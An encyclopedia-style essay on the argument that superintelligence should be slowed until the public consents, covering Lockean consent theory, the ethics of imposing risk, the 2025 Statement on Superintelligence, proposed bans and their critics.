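# Democratic consent and legitimacy as grounds for slowing the arrival of superintelligence

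## The argument that superintelligence needs public consent

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It remains hypothetical, but leading AI developers state it as their goal. Some scientists, philosophers and campaigners argue that it should arrive more slowly because the people whose lives it would endanger and transform have never agreed to it. The argument draws on the view of John Locke and other political philosophers that nobody may rule people without their consent, and on the rule in modern medicine that doctors must get a patient's consent before exposing them to danger. Consent is harder to get for superintelligence than in either of those cases because everyone alive would have to be asked.

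Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition of October 2025, refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while the treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) omits "essentially". The term gained a much broader official meaning on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order takes its definition from an existing statute on AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that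 humans define. That includes spam filters. The broader meaning matters for consent because a parent who welcomes "Super Intelligence" in a school has accepted only some classroom software.

### The argument in four steps

The argument appears in pieces across essays, petitions and interviews. Assembled, it runs as follows.

1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to grave and irreversible risk and change.
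2. Imposing such risk and change on people requires their consent, or an adequate substitute for it.
3. People have not given that consent, and nothing adequate has taken its place.
4. Until that changes, the builders should not proceed at the present pace.

The first step of the argument concerns both risk and change. On risk, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that activating a superintelligence whose goals were not aligned with human ones would be irreversible, because humans could not regain control of it or change its goals. People disagree about how likely this is. *An International Agreement* reports that many put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, in which she found it hard to be extremely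 confident either that AI systems seeking power against human wishes pose a large existential risk or that they pose none. That modest finding may be enough for the consent argument, since people ordinarily expect to be asked about much smaller chances of death.

The other half, change, does not depend on anything going wrong. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, expects superhuman AI to concentrate power in a few companies or governments and to automate most mental work, and he holds that many such risks would remain even if engineers solved the alignment problem. A sceptic about extinction can therefore still accept the first step. But the step is weaker when it rests on change alone, because societies adopted electricity and the internet without a vote, and few people think that was wrong. Defenders have to explain how superintelligence differs, and their best answer is that the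 change would be at once deep, irreversible and inescapable.

The clearest illustration of the second step is a taxi ride in Häggström's (2025) *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A passenger is riding with two close family members towards a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes if it worked but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger declines, and it seems plain that the driver was obliged to ask. Häggström compares the driver with the head of OpenAI deciding whether to release GPT-5, at that time the company's next model. He grants that the cases differ, since nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case and both the possible benefit and the possible loss are vastly larger. Another difference is that the driver asked the passenger, while OpenAI had asked few or none of the eight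 billion people concerned.

Imposing a risk on people means exposing them to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A driver who attempts a dangerous gap without asking his passengers has put them at risk even if he clears it. The objection to releasing GPT-5 without public consent therefore still stands, even though GPT-5 did not end the world. Häggström gives the example of the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them studied the question, judged ignition very unlikely, and added that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. Ignition was impossible, but the people in charge did not know that.

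The taxi example also makes the second step look easier than it is, because three passengers can each have a veto. Häggström observes that if eight billion people each had one, every large project would stop, including those that have made societies rich. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson holds that anything less than a veto is no longer informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström concludes that the medical model does not carry over to technologies on this scale, and asks instead for collective consent that is democratically legitimate. This is why the second step includes the words "or an adequate substitute". The argument depends heavily on them, because if a critic shows that no substitute is both adequate and achievable, the requirement becomes a permanent ban. Theories of risk imposition also disagree about which risks need consent at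 all.

The third step is a factual claim, which Aguirre states in the press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." For Häggström, asking would mean holding elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and voters who know the subject. In August 2025 he saw neither. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts part of the blame on governments. In remarks carried by Fortune (2026), he said that governments are guilty of a dereliction of duty if they let private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth".

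The fourth step concerns pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without necessarily halting them. This step has a gap. If creating superintelligence without consent wrongs people, it wrongs them at any speed, so it is not obvious why a slower pace should satisfy anyone. The most likely repair is to say that the wrong lies in creating superintelligence, not in the research leading up to it. Slower research then leaves time to ask for people's consent before superintelligence is created, which is all this version of the argument requires. Others, including Aguirre, draw the stronger conclusion that work on superintelligence should stop until people have answered. Aguirre accepts that humanity might choose to go further, but he thinks that decision should belong to "humanity as a whole". In both versions, the restriction ends once people consent.

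### How it differs from the safety argument

A more familiar case for delay rests on danger alone. *An International Agreement* proposes to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence on the grounds that, if built with anything like current techniques, it would lead to human extinction. Neither that premise nor the simplest calculation of what is at stake involves consent. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people gives an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, which Häggström thinks deserves serious weight even though he distrusts arithmetic that multiplies tiny chances by enormous losses. The 2025 Statement asks for scientific consensus on safety and for public buy-in as separate conditions, and two imagined cases show why one could be met without the other.

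Transforming every part of society without clear democratic consent seems unjust to Häggström, even if no catastrophe follows. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence and can prove that it will stay under human control. It cures diseases, and within five years it does nearly all the work that people used to do for pay. The company's board has decided who gets what, and no parliament voted on any of this. Someone worried only about safety would have no objection left, but Häggström would still object to the lack of consent.

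Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that the powerful need proper authority and legitimate procedures as well as good aims. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects and options when they cannot do the same in return. Such power is in tension with individual freedom, equal standing and collective self-government, even when its aims are good. Lazar was writing about systems already in use, such as software that informs bail decisions, but his reasoning applies more strongly as the power grows. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) applies a similar idea to superintelligent systems themselves, whose decisions could be technically correct but still lack legitimacy if made without due process.

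Locke's tradition offers a response to the natural objection that nobody has been wronged if everybody ends up better off. *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* (Dietrich, 2014) examines why people's interest in having a state fails to justify the state's power over them. On this view, a benefit gives people a reason to agree, but it doesn't mean they have agreed. Those who judge institutions purely by results will not be persuaded, and will see no wrong in the first case.

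Suppose a system carries a 2% chance of human extinction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given 2% as his own "Faust parameter", his name for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Suppose also that the developers publish everything they know, every country debates the matter for years, and large majorities vote to go ahead because they want the cures. Most of the consent objection would then be answered, leaving only the claims of those who voted no and those who could not vote. The safety objection would be just as strong as before. A person could think the public had made a terrible mistake and still accept that the public had the right to decide.

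Even when the public agrees to a risk, the terms of the agreement matter, because accepting the risk of one release does not mean accepting the combined risk of many. Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to each release separately. If every new model carried an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98^*n*, which drops below one half at the thirty-fifth release.

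The consent argument and the safety argument overlap in practice. People cannot give informed consent to a danger that nobody can estimate, so poor safety science undermines both consent and safety. But anyone who would stop asking for public agreement once safety tests found no problems is making the safety argument.

### What counts as consent

In passages from 1976, reproduced in *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*, the philosopher A. John Simmons describes consenting as giving another person a special right to act where normally only the consenter is free to act. On his account, consent is deliberate and voluntary, and both sides understand that it changes their rights. Merely liking or tolerating an outcome does not meet this description.

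Actual consent is agreement that a person really gives. It is valid only if three conditions hold. The person must have adequate information, which for superintelligence would include the range of expert opinion on the danger and an account of what life would be like if all went well. The person must agree voluntarily, not because of threats, deception or desperate need. And the person must have the power to refuse, meaning that a "no" would change what happens. The last condition is the hardest to meet for superintelligence, because one system would affect people who refused it as well as those who agreed.

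Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from conduct. Locke needed the idea because, as the Fraser Institute's *The Obligation to Obey Legislation and Its Radical Limits* (2022) points out, the typical subject of William and Mary had never signed a contract to join political society. He therefore counted staying in a country and enjoying its protection as consent. David Hume objected in *Of the Original Contract* that we can't infer consent from the conduct of a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and stays there because his only alternative is to jump into the sea. The modern counterpart of Locke's resident is the person who uses a chatbot. That person may well be agreeing to the product and its terms, but use would count as agreement to superintelligence only if the user understood it that way and could have prevented superintelligence by abstaining. Neither is plausible for an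 ordinary customer.

Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under stated conditions, though nobody has asked them. A surgeon can justifiably rely on it to operate on an unconscious patient, because the patient cannot answer and delay could be fatal. The public can be asked about superintelligence, so the guess that fully informed people would accept it for its benefits is a poor substitute for asking them. Opponents can guess with equal confidence that fully informed people would refuse.

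### Legitimacy, belief in it, and wisdom

Consent matters to this debate mainly as a source of legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. *Legitimacy*, in the Encyclopedia of the Philosophy of Law and Social Philosophy, treats it as an organisation's standing to exercise authority and power. Social scientists often use the word to mean perceived legitimacy instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that for Max Weber, legitimacy lay in people's faith in a political order, whether they trusted it because it was old, because they believed in its rulers or because it followed the law. Surveys can measure that faith, but not whether an organisation has the right to decide. A company might be popular yet have no right to risk strangers' lives, and a parliament might have every right to regulate that company even if most voters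 despise the parliament.

Whether a decision is wise is a separate question from whether the people making it have the authority to do so. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, invokes what the philosopher David Estlund calls the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of inferring from someone's knowing better that they have the right to command. A laboratory could be correct that building superintelligence soon would save millions of lives and still lack the authority to build it, and an electorate could choose badly even with full authority to decide.

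Joseph Raz's "service conception", which Rost also discusses, does count good results towards the right to rule. It holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. Rost adds that people must be able to judge the authority's record for themselves. That condition makes it harder to defend the builders on Raz's view, since an irreversible act that nobody has attempted before has no record to judge.

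### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Philosophers could once treat all this as a matter for later generations. That has changed because of the companies' stated aim, and because AI systems now do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. In March 2025 Aguirre argued that once AI matches human researchers at this work, runaway growth in capability becomes likely. Giella quotes a recent warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI builds better AI. In early December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

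Official responses have so far dealt with safety more than with consent. On the day of the renaming order, Trump also announced a voluntary pact with the heads of the largest AI companies. Under the terms reported in TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the signatories promise internal controls and outside audits, and appear free to choose their own evaluators. Full compliance would make the systems safer without giving the public any say in whether to build superintelligence. Voters can repeal a bad law after living under it, but consent to an irreversible act has to come first, and faster research leaves less time to seek it.

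## The 2025 call to wait for public buy-in

The best-known call to wait for public agreement is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released on 22 October 2025. FLI is a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once it has "strong public buy-in". The only other text is a short preamble on the promise and dangers of AI.

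The signatories include people who seldom agree about politics. Hardin lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton alongside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry, Admiral Mike Mullen, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the Pope's adviser on AI also signed. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did too, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

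More than 15,000 people signed on the first day and almost 65,000 by the end of the month. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures, about one for every 60,000 people worldwide, after checking email addresses and filtering out spam and duplicates. People who disagreed had nothing to sign, so the total is evidence of how far the objection has spread among prominent and motivated people, but poor evidence of public opinion.

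### Two conditions, both necessary

Both conditions must hold before anyone may lift the prohibition, so scientists and the public each have a veto. Meeting both would not oblige a government to lift it, because "not lifted before" sets only the earliest point at which it could be lifted.

In most industries, a company may sell a new product unless a regulator finds a reason to stop it, but makers of medicines and nuclear reactors need approval first. The signatories want to treat superintelligence like medicines and reactors. They would also require public buy-in, which drug regulators do not consider when they judge whether a medicine is safe and effective.

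The Statement sets no order for the two conditions, though public support would be better informed, and so mean more, if it came second.

### Applying "strong public buy-in"

Suppose scientists do eventually agree, and a company asks its government to lift the prohibition. An official would then have to decide whether strong public buy-in exists. The Statement does not specify whose support counts, how much support is strong enough, who certifies the result, or whether the public can later change its mind.

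The term "buy-in" is ambiguous. It comes from business, where managers seek it for plans they have already made. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, remembers hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI", meaning AI of roughly human ability, or people would be angry and stop it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz records the remark in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. If buy-in is only a favourable attitude, a good advertising campaign could produce it, but that would not be consent in Simmons's sense.

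"Strong" presumably means less than unanimous, so committed minorities on either side would have no veto. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) presents the view of one such minority. It is an essay by a self-described believer that creating superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty. The essay fairly claims that these believers' voices must count if everyone's do. Under the Statement, though, they would have to persuade many other people before anyone could act on their view.

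Withdrawal of public support is harder, because it can have an effect only while a system is still in development. Support would therefore have to last from the end of the prohibition until the system was created, perhaps several years later, and somebody would have to keep checking it.

The simplest way to apply the condition is to require a majority in an opinion poll. FLI leaned this way in its press release, citing a poll of Americans as evidence that buy-in was lacking. But to use a poll to lift the prohibition, governments would have to agree in advance on the question, the population and a threshold that allows for error. A random sample of 1,000 people is accurate to about three percentage points either way, so a rule requiring 60% support would need a result of around 63% to be reasonably safe. The wording of the question would matter at least as much, since someone might accept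 superintelligence in principle but reject one company's plan for it. A poll also has no legal force, so an official or a parliament would still have to act on it.

In the same press release, Bengio asks for something firmer. He wants the public to have "a much stronger say in decisions", which suggests a binding vote. A vote in a legislature would answer most of the official's questions, because the count is public, the constitution sets the threshold, and a later legislature can reverse the result. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026) on 25 March would require such a vote to end a pause. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts a law that safeguards the public from AI's dangers. But legislators can approve things that most voters oppose, especially when other issues decided the election. Congress also represents only about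 4% of the people whom superintelligence would affect.

A global process fits the consent argument best and is the furthest from existing. It would need a rule for how much weight to give countries and how much to give population. Tuvalu would count for as much as India if each state had one vote, while India and China would together hold more than a third of the votes if they were allocated by population. The process would also need some way to hear people whose governments do not hold free elections. The closest approach so far came at the United Nations in September 2026, when several world leaders urged restraint. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published that week, bases its argument on risks to safety and security. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), FLI's director welcomed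 the leaders' calls for pacing but thought the situation urgent enough to need practical solutions as well.

The legislative vote is the only one of the three that existing institutions could carry out now. A defender of the Statement could reasonably adopt it as a first step, with each country's parliament deciding for its own laboratories, while admitting that people elsewhere would still have had no say.

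### From the 2023 pause letter to the Statement

FLI had raised the democratic objection before, in a March 2023 open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not, it said, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium", a line that Sanders's office later quoted in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The letter asked whether humans should automate away all jobs, build minds that might replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation, and said that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

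That sentence ruled out unelected leaders as the deciders but did not say who should decide instead. The public would also have had no part in ending the proposed pause, which had a fixed minimum length. No major laboratory paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, which was easy to do because it required nothing specific of them and did not mention the public. The 2025 Statement turned the complaint about unelected leaders into a condition that the public must support superintelligence before its development goes ahead.

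### The demand in 2026

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the British government in the House of Lords whether it would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. His best precedent, which he took from Baroness Harding, was Britain's limit on embryo research. In the 1980s a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed banning experiments on human embryos beyond 14 days, when scientists could keep one alive for only two. The example suits the consent argument well because Britain settled the moral question before researchers could reach the limit.

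The peers who invoked the Statement's conditions gave different accounts of them. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Baroness Foster described a prohibition that would last until there is "scientific and public consensus". Consensus requires much wider agreement than buy-in, and the public may never reach it on a divisive subject. Lord Clement-Jones gave both conditions almost word for word but credited them to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a separate September 2025 appeal that only suggested examples of what governments might ban. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium to last until developers could build wisdom and love into machines and shut them down safely, conditions that did not include public support.

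Several speakers who took the danger seriously still opposed or doubted a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable and preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence that would consult experts. Lord Markham feared that a one-sided halt would leave the field to North Korea or terrorists. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, offered no moratorium. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) reports her argument that Britain would best protect itself by leading in AI. She also said that "boosting public trust in the technology is vital to AI adoption". On that view, ministers need the public's trust so that people will use AI, and the question of whether people permit it to be built is left out.

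The condition reached a wider set of organisations in March, through *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its endorsers range from the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers to the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. One clause, which the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces, repeats the Statement's prohibition with a small change, requiring consensus that superintelligence "can be done safely" rather than that it "will be done safely". The newer wording is easier to satisfy, since a safe method might exist even if a hurried company did not use it. The clause also repeats the phrase "strong public buy-in" without defining it.

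### Designs for a prohibition

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most detailed design. It is by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who present it as an example of how the Statement's prohibition could work in practice. The draft would limit the computation used to train AI models, forbidding any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetical operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. By the researchers' figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit.

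The draft would also restrict some AI research, because better algorithms can make up for less computation. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The researchers want few parties to be able to change it, so that it can adapt quickly, and they want the halt to last until the critical problems of alignment are solved. Those reasons make sense for safety, but they leave out the public buy-in that the Statement also calls for, because two governments could end the halt without asking anyone else.

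On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for offenders and the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the ban as permanent and the bill as unlikely to pass in the Congress then sitting. The sponsors' summary has no public buy-in clause. Because a permanent ban in an ordinary statute lasts only until a later Congress repeals it, a legislative vote could end this one without any requirement that scientists agree first.

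Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a later petition that the Center for AI Safety is delivering to lawmakers, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements but also omits public approval. Drafters may leave out this condition because they know how to specify a limit on computation but not how to specify public buy-in. Legislators may also think their own vote supplies that buy-in. Either way, the part of the Statement based on consent has so far influenced proposed rules less than the part based on safety.

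### The critics and their answers

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, thought the Statement too vague to be useful. He argued that any real policy that carried it out would feel less pleasant to sign. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people first have to learn how many others share their concern, and that detailed plans can follow. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said campaigners were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour was far easier to regulate. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement and reports the exchange, doubts that this difference affects the principle.

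Tegmark's analogy works for the word "superintelligence", which legislators can define later, as they defined childhood. It does not work for "strong public buy-in", because the campaigners against child labour never promised to allow it again once enough people approved, so they did not need to say how much approval would be enough. Legislators would have to set that threshold in a law, even though a petition can leave it open.

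The vagueness has already had consequences. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which contains a prohibition clause. When Sanders and Casar proposed a ban six months later, the group's chief executive praised them for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

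Other critics say the Statement is effectively a ban. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's post made a better argument, asking whether any technology, from fire to the printing press to cellphones, had ever met the two conditions. If none has, a prohibition that lasts until they are met will be permanent. Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, had already addressed this objection in Hardin's press release, saying, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it could cause human extinction. That defends the first condition well but doesn't address the second, under which even a system with excellent safety measures would have to wait for public buy-in.

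Mowshowitz defends the Statement by reading it as forbidding only actions with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence into being. He argues that critics such as Krishnan, who believe even human-level AI is far off, should expect a reasonable version of this prohibition to barely affect AI development for years. But the published designs give the critics some support, because both would stop much more than the Statement describes. The draft treaty would halt progress before AI could automate AI research, well short of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar would ban systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, whereas the Statement concerns systems that significantly outperform every human at nearly all of them. Neither design would take existing chatbots away from ordinary users.

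Ball worried most about enforcement. He feared that keeping everyone on earth from building superintelligence would take a global body with essentially unchecked power, which might be worse than the danger it prevented. Alexander questioned whether enforcement required such a body, and whether even that would be worse than doing nothing. Another supporter noted that governments routinely ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. The researchers behind the draft treaty concede that their plan opens "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they believe it opens fewer than the present course does.

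Ball's worry is also a consent objection. A council of two governments that inspects the world's chips and forbids some kinds of research would exercise power over billions of people who never chose it. The Statement's supporters make the same objection to the laboratories. They can reply that later governments could dissolve the council and lift the prohibition, while nobody could undo a superintelligence that had escaped human control. That reply depends on the council giving up its powers when asked, so anyone who relies on it needs to say who could make the council do so.

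## When imposing a risk on others requires their consent

The *Statement on Superintelligence* assumes that developers need the public's agreement before putting everyone in danger. But people routinely endanger others without asking, as when they drive past pedestrians or fly planes over towns. Anyone who wants superintelligence to wait for consent therefore needs a principle that requires consent for building it but not for driving. The philosopher Robert Nozick posed the underlying problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

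### The right not to be put at risk

The simplest principle is that everyone has a right not to have risks of harm imposed on them. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) calls this the Risk Thesis and defends it on the grounds that it explains our moral judgments about particular cases. Playing Russian roulette on a stranger is wrong even if the gun doesn't fire. Exposing someone to radiation in an experiment can be permissible if they volunteered, but not if they haven't agreed. The right explains why consent matters here, because the person who holds it can waive it.

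Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose work on rights McCarthy builds on, rejected the Risk Thesis. She found it hard to believe that a motorist infringes a passer-by's rights by exposing her to a one-in-ten-million chance of death, as the thesis implies. She also noted that people who impose a risk usually owe nothing if no harm follows, which would be odd if they had infringed a right.

In "Imposing Risks" (1986), Thomson imagined that she turned on her stove and accidentally caused her neighbour's death. She held that she was permitted to turn on the stove, yet ought not to have caused the death. This raises the question of whether luck affects what a person was permitted to do. If it does, a company that takes a risk in building superintelligence and causes no harm may have done nothing wrong. McCarthy assumes that it doesn't, so two otherwise identical acts that carry the same risk are either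 both permissible or both impermissible, whatever their outcomes. He concedes that much can be said for the other view.

A related dispute is whether people can be harmed by "pure" risks, which never cause the harm they threaten and which the person at risk never knows about. Claire Finkelstein and John Oberdiek both hold that they can. Oberdiek argues that a pure risk reduces a person's autonomy, much as a trap hidden on a path takes away a safe route from a walker who happens to go another way. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* disputes their view and points out that if risk is not a harm, nobody can condemn a risky act for the harm that the risk itself does.

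The consent argument can hold whether or not a pure risk, meaning one that never materializes and that the people exposed don't know about, counts as a harm. An act can violate someone's rights without harming them, as when a person walks through a stranger's house without permission and leaves everything in place. Superintelligence is not a pure risk in any case, because many of the people exposed to it know about it and some are afraid.

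### Why such a right seems to forbid driving

The main objection to a right against risk is that it forbids too much. The reasoning goes as follows.

1. People have a right not to be killed.
2. They therefore have a right that nobody increase their chance of being killed, however slightly.
3. Every car journey slightly increases that chance for people near the road, and every flight does so for people below.
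4. Infringing a right is wrong unless the person who holds it consents.
5. Motorists and airlines therefore need the consent of everyone they expose, and any one of those people can stop them.

If imposing a risk always required the consent of everyone exposed to it, any resident could veto anyone else's driving. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the outcome as "a society of stalemates".

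Critics of the consent argument can object that if a one-in-ten-million risk is enough to require consent, driving is as illegitimate as building superintelligence, and almost nobody thinks driving is illegitimate. Defenders need a reply that permits driving but still rules out building superintelligence without consent. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two possible replies. One is that only risks above some threshold violate rights. The other is that people may sometimes infringe a right without consent, provided they compensate for it.

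### Setting a minimum probability

A risk threshold would easily exempt ordinary driving from the consent requirement. If consent were required only for risks of death above 1 in 100,000, an ordinary car journey would fall below the threshold, while a 1% chance of extinction would be a thousand times above it.

But any particular threshold seems arbitrary. Nozick observed that the natural-rights tradition sets no minimum for harms that are certain, since stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights, and he could see no reason to set one for probabilities. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* adds that setting a limit without regard to the benefits is implausible. A 1-in-50,000 risk might be reasonable for an ambulance but outrageous for a stunt.

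McCarthy's objection matters more for superintelligence. He imagines that Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If Smith dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. A threshold between those two figures would protect the neighbour but none of the million, even though using the river would kill one person on average and using the pond would almost certainly kill nobody. The same threshold would allow a company to impose a one-in-a-million risk of extinction without infringing anyone's rights, despite the expected toll of 8,000 deaths.

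### Weighing the danger against the good

McCarthy's own solution is to drop the idea that rights are absolute. He borrows an example in which someone needs a small amount of a drug to live, and the only supply belongs to someone away on holiday. Taking it is permissible, although it infringes the owner's rights. It would not be permissible to take it for mild pleasure, or from an owner who needed it to survive. The greater the burden on the person whose right is infringed, the more good the act must do.

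On McCarthy's view, motorists need little justification for driving because each journey adds so little risk. Speeding needs a much stronger justification, such as a critically injured passenger. Exposing someone to very high levels of radiation without their consent is wrong in normal circumstances, no matter how much good it does. Superintelligence could do enormous good, but to justify imposing its risks without consent, developers would have to show that the good sufficiently outweighs the danger. McCarthy also allows that there may be burdens so great that no amount of good could justify imposing them without consent.

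He also thinks that even when the good would justify a risk, the person imposing it should seek consent first unless asking would be "unduly onerous", though she need not obtain it. Asking is often too onerous for everyday risks because it is hard to know who will bear them, or because they are tiny and spread over very many people. Neither reason excuses the developers of superintelligence as easily. Everyone would bear the risk, so it is clear whom to ask, and many estimates of the danger are far from tiny. Asking billions of people would be a heavy burden, but how much burden is too much should depend on what is at stake. This is perhaps the best support that the philosophy of risk gives to the consent argument, though it does not establish a duty to accept the answer.

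McCarthy's approach also applies to Stuart Russell's comparison of AI development to Russian roulette. McCarthy considers a man who takes a drive in the country every Sunday, which exposes Jones, who lives by the road, to a one-in-a-million risk of death. The drive seems permissible, but playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun seems wrong to many people, even though the danger to Jones and the man's enjoyment are the same. McCarthy suggests that the difference lies in the man's intentions, because the danger is part of the point of the game but only a side effect of the drive. Russell's comparison fits the possible size of the risk from AI, but the developers' intentions are closer to the Sunday driver's.

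### Paying for the risk

Nozick asked why society should forbid people to violate one another's boundaries, if they could instead pay full compensation afterwards. One of his answers was fear. If anyone could lawfully break your arm and then pay for it, you would worry about it constantly, and nobody would compensate the many people who worried but were never attacked. Another was that compensation afterwards gives victims too little, because it only restores what they lost, while someone who is asked in advance can demand a share of the gains. Nozick also recognised that no payment can make up for some injuries.

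All of this applies to superintelligence. People already fear it, including some it may never hurt. If developers needed the public's consent, people could bargain for a share of the wealth or stronger safeguards. If everyone died, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

Nozick thought that society could also owe compensation to people it stops from imposing risks. If it forbids someone a risky activity that is common and important in most people's lives, such as driving for a person with epilepsy, it must compensate them for the disadvantage. But it owes nothing to someone it forbids to play Russian roulette on others. A company that had to stop building superintelligence would probably have no claim under this principle, since hardly anyone builds superintelligence and nobody needs to build it to live a normal life.

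McCarthy compares two ways to compensate people for a risk. Under his Natural Lottery Rule, the person who imposes the risk pays only those who are harmed. Most accident law works this way, and its great advantage is that nobody needs to know the probability of harm beforehand. The rule could also work for some lesser harms from superintelligence, such as lost jobs, if the companies could afford it, but it cannot work for extinction.

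Under his Direct Payment Rule, everyone at risk receives a payment whether or not harm follows. The sums would be vast. In 2001, British regulators valued preventing one death at about £1 million when they judged safety measures. At that rate, a 1% risk of death would be worth £10,000 to each person, or £80 trillion for eight billion people, which is close to a year's output of the world economy. The regulators stressed that their figure did not measure proper compensation for a death, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of scale. It also requires a probability that everyone agrees on, and there is none for superintelligence.

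### What consent can and cannot do

The philosopher Douglas MacLean points out in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* (2012) that consent separates life-saving surgery from assault with a deadly weapon. His earlier *Risk and Consent* (1982) argues that consent is also the most promising way to justify decisions by central authorities that expose people to risk. Attempts to settle how safe is safe enough by appeal to justice, rights or efficiency are, he argues, unlikely to make much progress. But he holds that actual consent is impossible to obtain when a decision affects large numbers of people, so he turns to indirect kinds of consent, including what a reasonable person would agree to.

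McCarthy reports that Samuel Scheffler, in an essay on consent and risky activities, thought it unclear whether people have a general right against risk at all. Consent matters only where someone has a claim to give up. If pedestrians have no claim against careful motorists, motorists do not need their consent, and the paralysis problem disappears. But defenders of the consent argument must then show that people have a claim against the particular risk from superintelligence, and cannot assume one because the risk exists.

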